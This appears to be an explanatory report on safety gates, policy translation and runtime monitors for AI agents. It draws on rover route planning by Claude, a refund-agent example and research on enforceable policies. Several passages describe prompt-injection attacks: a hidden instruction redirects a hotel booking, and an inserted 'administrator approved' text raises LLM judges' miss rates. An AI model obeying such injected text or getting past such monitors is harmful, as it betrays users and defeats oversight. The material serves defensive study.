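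The later checks can't catch every misreading, because a trajectory can be safe without being the one the operator wanted. The form also includes some of the safety constraints. An operator can ask for a larger keep-out zone around the target, and the software uses a default if the request doesn't mention one. If the language model missed the larger zone, the optimizer would enforce the default and accept a trajectory that came closer than the operator had allowed. Takubo and colleagues' design reduces this danger by keeping the form readable, so a person can compare it with the request before the satellite moves.

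### Claude's two drives on Mars

A language model did a larger part of the planning for Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. Claude generated the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover starts its next instructions. JPL engineers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, data and lessons from years of driving. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic, it then joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticized its own work and revised it.

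The engineers controlled what went into the context, so hidden instructions were much less of a concern than for an agent that reads strangers' emails. They also had time to inspect the output. JPL says the simulation, which involved more than 500,000 telemetry variables, was meant to ensure that the instructions were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's position and predicted hazards along the way.

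The engineers had ground-level images that Claude lacked. After seeing the sand ripples in them, the rover drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The edit shows the value of a reviewer with a separate source of information, since a simulation built only from the orbital images might have missed the same details Claude did. JPL describes the route as the work of an AI "without the input of human route planners", which fairly describes who drafted the waypoints, but people prepared the inputs and edited the result.

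Claude chose the waypoints, and the rover's navigation system, AutoNav, chose much of the exact path between them. AutoNav takes stereo images of the ground ahead, builds a three-dimensional map and selects the safest path toward the next goal, as JPL's project manager Steven Lee explains in Geo News' *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026). Lee says that 90% of the rover's drives are autonomous. AutoNav needs waypoints because it can't see far ahead, but it can steer around a rock that the route planner missed.

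The two successful drives show that a general-purpose language model can write usable waypoints in a specialized command language, and that engineers can run its work through their existing checks. The engineers estimate that Claude could halve route-planning time, though two demonstrations are too few to measure that.

Two drives are also too few to establish how reliable the waypoints are. A process that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the 45.2 kilometres that the rover had driven by October 2026. They tested Claude, the simulation, the reviewers and AutoNav together, so their success doesn't show how the rover would have fared with unedited waypoints, or how often the checks would catch a dangerous route.

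Searches found no later drives planned by Claude up to late October 2026. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, Verma (2026), JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, writes that the team is still exploring generative AI to guide AutoNav. Verma also reports that engineers revised the rover's tilt and clearance limits after running simulations. For everyday driving, the mission still relies on AutoNav and on limits that people can read, test and change.

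## Why is a complete set of rules harder to write for an agent?

Limits that people can read and change protect a rover only from dangers that somebody thought to write down, and the same is true of an agent's policy. Rule completeness is the degree to which the rules cover all the actions they should prevent.

### Missed harms and over-blocking

Let *H* be the set of harmful actions that an agent might propose, and *A* the set of actions that the rules allow. The rules can make two kinds of error:

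missed harms = actions in both *H* and *A*

over-blocking = actions in neither *H* nor *A*

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month, of which 20 are harmful. The rules allow 900, including 2 of the harmful ones. They block the other 18, so on this sample they are 90% complete. They also block 82 of the 980 good refunds, about 8%.

Either error is easy to eliminate if you ignore the other. If *A* is empty, the agent can do no harm, but it is also useless. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) therefore requires a program that monitors another to be both sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves behaviour that already obeys the policy unchanged.

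A gate that allows everything no rule forbids requires its author to list every harm, and it lets through any the author omits. Under default deny, the gate refuses everything no rule permits, so the author must list every acceptable action instead. An omission then blocks an acceptable action, which people notice sooner than a missed harm. But authors permit actions by category, so a permit for refunds up to $100 covers thousands of possible refunds, some of them harmful.

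Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the situation. In a test of FORGE, the gate that tracks what influenced each action, a user wanted the highest-rated Paris hotel below a certain price for 1 to 5 May. A hidden instruction told the agent to book the most expensive hotel there for the same dates. Palumbo and colleagues report that the rules let some of these bookings through. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the dates were the user's own, as they would be in a legitimate booking, and no rule compared the hotel's price with the user's limit.

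Rules that refer to more facts can reduce over-blocking considerably. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. The broad policy blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. The finer policy checked where each argument came from and whether the user had asked for that kind of action. In all three rows below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

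| Rules in force | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Broad policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Finer policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The finer policy nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with little loss of security, but it took more rules, and some of those rules needed further rules to fix them. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the policy uses the file listing to work out which file that is. After the deletion, the agent could list the files again and delete the next largest, which now also fits the request. The researchers added a rule that refuses the deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing the agent has seen. This prevents the second deletion, but it would also refuse a proper deletion if a larger file appeared between two listings.

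### Where the rules come from

EO-1's engineers wrote rules for one spacecraft with a known set of commands. They could consult past records and subsystem experts, but their models still contained errors.

An agent's designer usually has less to work from than a spacecraft's designer, and the agent's tools keep changing. Adding one tool to a catalogue of 60 creates 120 new ordered pairs with the existing tools, and any of them might be harmful even if each tool is safe alone. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the risk in agents to such combinations. The paper limits its method to agents with a single task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

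The shop's agent also has more varied users than a spacecraft does. A spacecraft takes its goals from one organisation, whose staff know the flight rules, while the agent takes requests from anyone, including people who word requests in ways the policy's author didn't anticipate and people who want money they aren't owed.

Vague wording in a policy also makes it hard to turn into rules. Suppose the shop's handbook lets staff offer "an appropriate refund" for a late delivery. An experienced employee might give $5 on a $20 order and $40 on a ruined birthday present. A programmer has to replace "appropriate" with something a gate can evaluate. A fixed percentage is exact but arbitrary. A second language model could judge each case, but it will sometimes be wrong, and asking a manager is slow. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) lists ambiguous and context-dependent wording as a source of incomplete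 or incorrect rules from its own translation software.

Software can help collect rules. ActGov, from Zhang and colleagues, has a language model draft them from the tools' specifications, records of ordinary tasks, and records of successful attacks. The ordinary tasks expose rules that are too strict, and the attacks expose missing ones. A solver then searches for any situation in which the draft rules would permit something that a stated security requirement forbids. This is a stronger check than reading the rules through, but the solver searches only situations that ActGov's fixed list of facts can describe. If the list doesn't include whether a parcel arrived intact, the solver can't find a gap that depends on the parcel's condition.

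### Errors in turning a policy into code

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) measured how often translating written access rules into a policy goes wrong, using 714 sentences from four public datasets. For each sentence, a language model filled in a form with who may, must or must not do what, and under which condition. Ordinary software then turned the forms into a policy.

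The translations were faithful to 95.7% of the sentences and wrong for 31. The researchers' earlier system, which relied on commercial models, was wrong for 70. They marked the outputs themselves, but without knowing which method had produced each one. An error rate of 4.3% sounds low until it applies to a whole document. If errors are independent, the chance of translating a 40-sentence policy without a mistake is

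0.957⁴⁰ ≈ 0.17

Constrained decoding made every output compile, compared with 95.5% without it, but a rule can compile and still have the wrong meaning. For example, a sentence might let a user see a patient's medical identifier, while the rule generated from it grants access to the patient's whole record. The researchers had earlier put errors of this sort into correct policies on purpose, and five tests of the policies' structure caught only 9.2% of them.

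Checking the meaning of each rule worked much better. The software translated each rule back into English, and a language model compared the translation with the original sentence. This comparison and a few simple coded checks flagged about 75 sentences (10.5%) for human review, and those sentences contained 26 of the 31 errors. If the reviewer corrected all 26, a 40-sentence policy would have about a 75% chance of having no errors.

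Some errors may have no agreed correction. Two people who classified the sentences independently sometimes disagreed about what type of rule a sentence stated. Their agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The target language may also be too limited to express a written rule. Habib and colleagues export their policies to a language that cannot express conditions. For a rule that lets doctors read a record when the patient consents, one version of the export keeps the consent condition only as a comment, so doctors can read the record even without consent and harmful access may go unblocked. A stricter version omits the permission, so doctors cannot read the record even with consent.

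Palumbo and colleagues tested whole policies instead of individual sentences. They had a language model translate τ²-bench's airline policy into FORGE's rules five times, then ran each translation on 15 simulated conversations that had not been used to develop it. Two of the five translations matched the hand-written policy's score, as did one of five translations from an earlier version of the software.

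Most of the failures came from misplacing one condition. Under the written policy, a customer may cancel if

business class, *or* the airline cancelled the flight, *or* booked within 24 hours, *or* (insured *and* a covered reason)

A covered reason, such as illness, matters only to insured customers. The faulty translation required such a reason for every cancellation, so it blocked cancellations by customers who qualified in other ways.

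Testing had not revealed the mistake. Each translation had matched a language-model judge's verdict on every decision in its development runs. But those runs contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge had marked all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed. The translator and the judge were also the same model, so they could misread the policy in the same way.

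Formal analysis of the finished rules would probably have missed the faulty airline rule too. AWS gives two examples of what its Cedar Analysis detects. One is a rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, which can never apply. The other is a rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which always applies. The airline rule allows some cancellations and refuses others, so it has neither flaw.

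People can also leave rules out. The airline policy requires agents to make one tool call at a time. Palumbo and colleagues' hand-written rules omit this requirement, and agents broke it in 34.0% of the turns in which they used a tool with FORGE running. The violation is probably minor, but the gate could not stop it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even if the shop encoded every sentence correctly, there are some policies that no gate could enforce. The basic result comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before a violation. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Every run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair it.

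Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor that enforces it has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits everything, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if it tries to send a message.

A rule that a receipt must eventually follow every refund is not a safety property, because a monitor can never declare a violation. However long the customer has waited, the receipt could still arrive. With a 24-hour deadline, the monitor can declare a violation if no receipt has arrived by then.

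Confidentiality is difficult for a different reason. Suppose the agent's emails must not reveal whether a customer is on a fraud list. Whether an email reveals this depends partly on what the agent would have written if the customer were not on the list, but a monitor can check only what the agent did write. Schneider notes that monitors used for this purpose enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on sending email after reading the list. FORGE's labels work this way, so they block some harmless actions.

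Even some safety properties can't be enforced. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A gate can detect that the 24-hour deadline for a receipt is near, but it can't stop time from passing, and blocking tool calls won't make the agent write the receipt.

The more powerful monitors that Ligatti and colleagues describe can hold back an action or insert one of their own. If every payment needs a confirmation, such a monitor can hold the payment until the program sends the confirmation, then release both. This is rarely practical for an agent, because it usually waits for the result of one call before making the next.

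### Four difficulties with agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies four difficulties that agents pose for the classical theory. Software may misjudge whether a rule applies, an action's effects may be irreversible, an action can carry unlimited data (such as any recipient or amount), and untrusted content can influence what the agent proposes. The paper proves separate results for these difficulties, under different assumptions.

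| Difficulty | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible effects | A gate can enforce a safety property exactly if its memory is enough to recognise the step that would break it | Every fact the rule uses is correct |
| Fallible judgments | No gate can improve on the best trade-off between misses and false blocks that its information allows | Blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes |
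| Unlimited data | Software can analyse spending caps and revoked permissions in advance, but not every rule in a richer language | Totals only rise, and rules compare them only with fixed limits |
| Untrusted content | An attack can add to the risk at every step, up to a calculable maximum | The attacker can change only a limited part of what the judge reads |

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and pays bills. It must stop sending email once the user revokes its access, and it must not pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day. A gate can enforce both rules exactly, given a correct record and a trusted clock. A third rule forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can decide whether an email contains personal information, so the gate will miss some violations or block some permitted emails.

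Developers can limit the misses by calibrating the judge on examples of violations, setting its threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. If the agent takes *n* steps and the acceptable risk for the whole task is δ, a miss rate of δ/*n* per step is enough. For a 5% risk over ten steps, the judge may miss at most 0.5% of violations. The guarantee depends on violations in use resembling the examples. Sometimes only a threshold that blocks everything meets the target.

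In Ray's experiment with 23 judges, the threshold calibrated to a target miss rate of 5% for a single decision blocked every request with every judge. The data contained only 35 violations, and Ray calibrated on half of them at a time, which is probably too few to certify a 5% miss rate however good the judge is. At a 10% target, one judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

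Calibration also gives little protection against someone who writes text to influence the judge. Ray added a short text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this text raised the miss rate of 8 of the 11 judges in this test by 20 to 60 percentage points.

The result on unlimited data is about what people can check before they switch a rule on. The shop's $100 limit compares a rising total with a constant, so a program can determine in advance whether the rule could ever take effect. Ray's guarantee doesn't cover a rule that a customer's refunds must not exceed their purchases, because that rule compares two totals. A gate could still apply the rule, since the arithmetic is simple.

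Two agents can behave identically without a gate but respond differently when a gate blocks a harmful call. One gives up, and the other tries something else harmful. Developers can't distinguish these agents from recordings of ungated runs, however carefully they score the judge on those recordings.

Ray therefore also ran a small agent with gates in place, for 949 attacked runs per condition. The strictest gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as evidence that blocking changed what the agent did next, though random variation between runs might explain some of them.

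### Starting from the harm

Rules missing from a written policy are hard to find by reading the policy. Hazard analysis starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. EO-1's subsystem experts did this when they listed ways the software might damage the satellite.

Doshi and colleagues apply an established method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list and change events and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

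The researchers first list everyone affected, what each person values, and the loss if the agent fails them. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice. From these losses, the researchers derive two rules that software can check. No email may contain information that its recipient should not see, and the agent must email every attendee immediately after each change to an event. They checked all runs of a formal model up to a fixed length and found leaks without the rules but none with them.

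The second rule has the weakness that Schneider's theory predicts. After the agent moves a meeting, a gate can refuse every call except the emails to the attendees. But if the agent stops without sending them, the gate has no call to refuse, and the attendees never learn of the change.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that itself performs hazard analyses. The hazards include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to a place in the code that enforces it. Both publications are hazard analyses. Neither goes as far as a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

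### An illustrative analysis of the refund agent

The following example, written in the style of EO-1's safeguards, uses a hypothetical shop whose agent can verify customers, cancel orders and issue refunds. It covers two hazards. A refund could go to someone other than the buyer, or the agent could cancel an order and the customer never get the money back.

| Layer | Refund goes to the wrong person | Order cancelled but not refunded |
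|---|---|---|
| Operating procedure | Staff handle every request to use a different account | Staff review unpaid cancellations each morning |
| Plan check | Rejects a plan that refunds before verifying the customer | Rejects a plan in which any path cancels without refunding |
| Policy gate | Denies a refund unless the account matches the one in the order record | Denies a cancellation unless the rules would also allow the full refund |
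| Payment system | Returns money only to the card that paid | Reserves the refund before the order system cancels |

The second hazard can arise even when each rule is sensible. Suppose a verified customer wants to cancel a $150 order. The agent may cancel orders for verified customers, so the gate allows the cancellation. The agent then requests a $150 refund, and the gate denies it because the limit is $100 per order. The customer now has neither the goods nor the money. The safeguard in the table is for the gate to check the refund before it allows the cancellation, so a person can take over while the order still exists.

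The layers against the first hazard are less independent than they look. If a fraudster has already changed the account in the order record, the gate will approve the wrong account. Checking against the payment system's own record of the card would still catch the mistake, unless that record is copied from the order record.

The shop could next run a year of refunds issued by human staff through the gate. Each refund the gate refuses would point to either a rule that is too strict or a mistake by the staff. Rare cases may be missing from the records. A situation that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of not appearing in 500 conversations. To guard against errors like the faulty airline translation, the shop could test each rule on at least one action it should allow and one it should deny. Someone will have to invent many of the harmful actions for these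 tests.

An independent checker would also help. A second programmer could write one from the handbook and the payment records, without seeing the gate's rules, much as EO-1's engineers wrote their safety monitor. Each night the checker would look for refunds to accounts that had never paid, totals above the limit, and cancellations without a refund. Like the EO-1 monitor, it would miss any hazard its sources omit.

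The shop could then give the agent authority in stages. At first the agent would only propose refunds, and staff would issue them. Next it might issue refunds of up to $20, then up to $100, and only later cancel orders. The shop should decide beforehand how much evidence each step requires. An agent that makes a harmful mistake in 1% of refunds has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 refunds without such a mistake, so 300 clean refunds would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. For the reason Ray gives, the first stage can't show how the agent reacts when the gate refuses it, so the shop needs a period in which the gate actually blocks calls and the sums are small.

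### When stopping halfway does harm

Fault protection can put a spacecraft in safe mode until staff work out what went wrong. An agent's nearest equivalent is to do nothing. In Ray's theory, doing nothing is always safe, because an action that never happens can't break a safety property. But the customer with the cancelled order is worse off each day the agent does nothing.

A safe state for the shop could usefully be defined as one that can last until a person responds without the loss growing. Which state is safe depends on how far the agent has got.

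| Where the agent stops | Safest next step |
|---|---|
| Before it cancels the order | Leave everything as it is |
| Order cancelled, refund reserved | Pay the refund automatically |
| Order cancelled, refund refused | Keep the goods in stock, tell the customer and alert a person |
| Refund requested, no reply from the payment system | Find out whether it went through before trying again |

In the second case, stopping is wrong and ordinary software should finish the job. In the fourth, a hasty retry could pay the customer twice. The shop can avoid the third case by reserving the money first, so a careful order of steps can replace some rules. Not every task allows this. If the agent cancels a flight to rebook the passenger on another, the old seat may be gone by the time the second booking fails.

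Handing the problem to a person is also safe only if that person has time to review it. In the month of 1,000 proposed refunds, the gate refused 100, and 82 of those were good. An employee who reviews all 100 has to spot the 18 harmful refunds while mostly approving ones that the rules should have allowed. Doshi and colleagues warn that too many requests for confirmation lead people to approve them out of habit.
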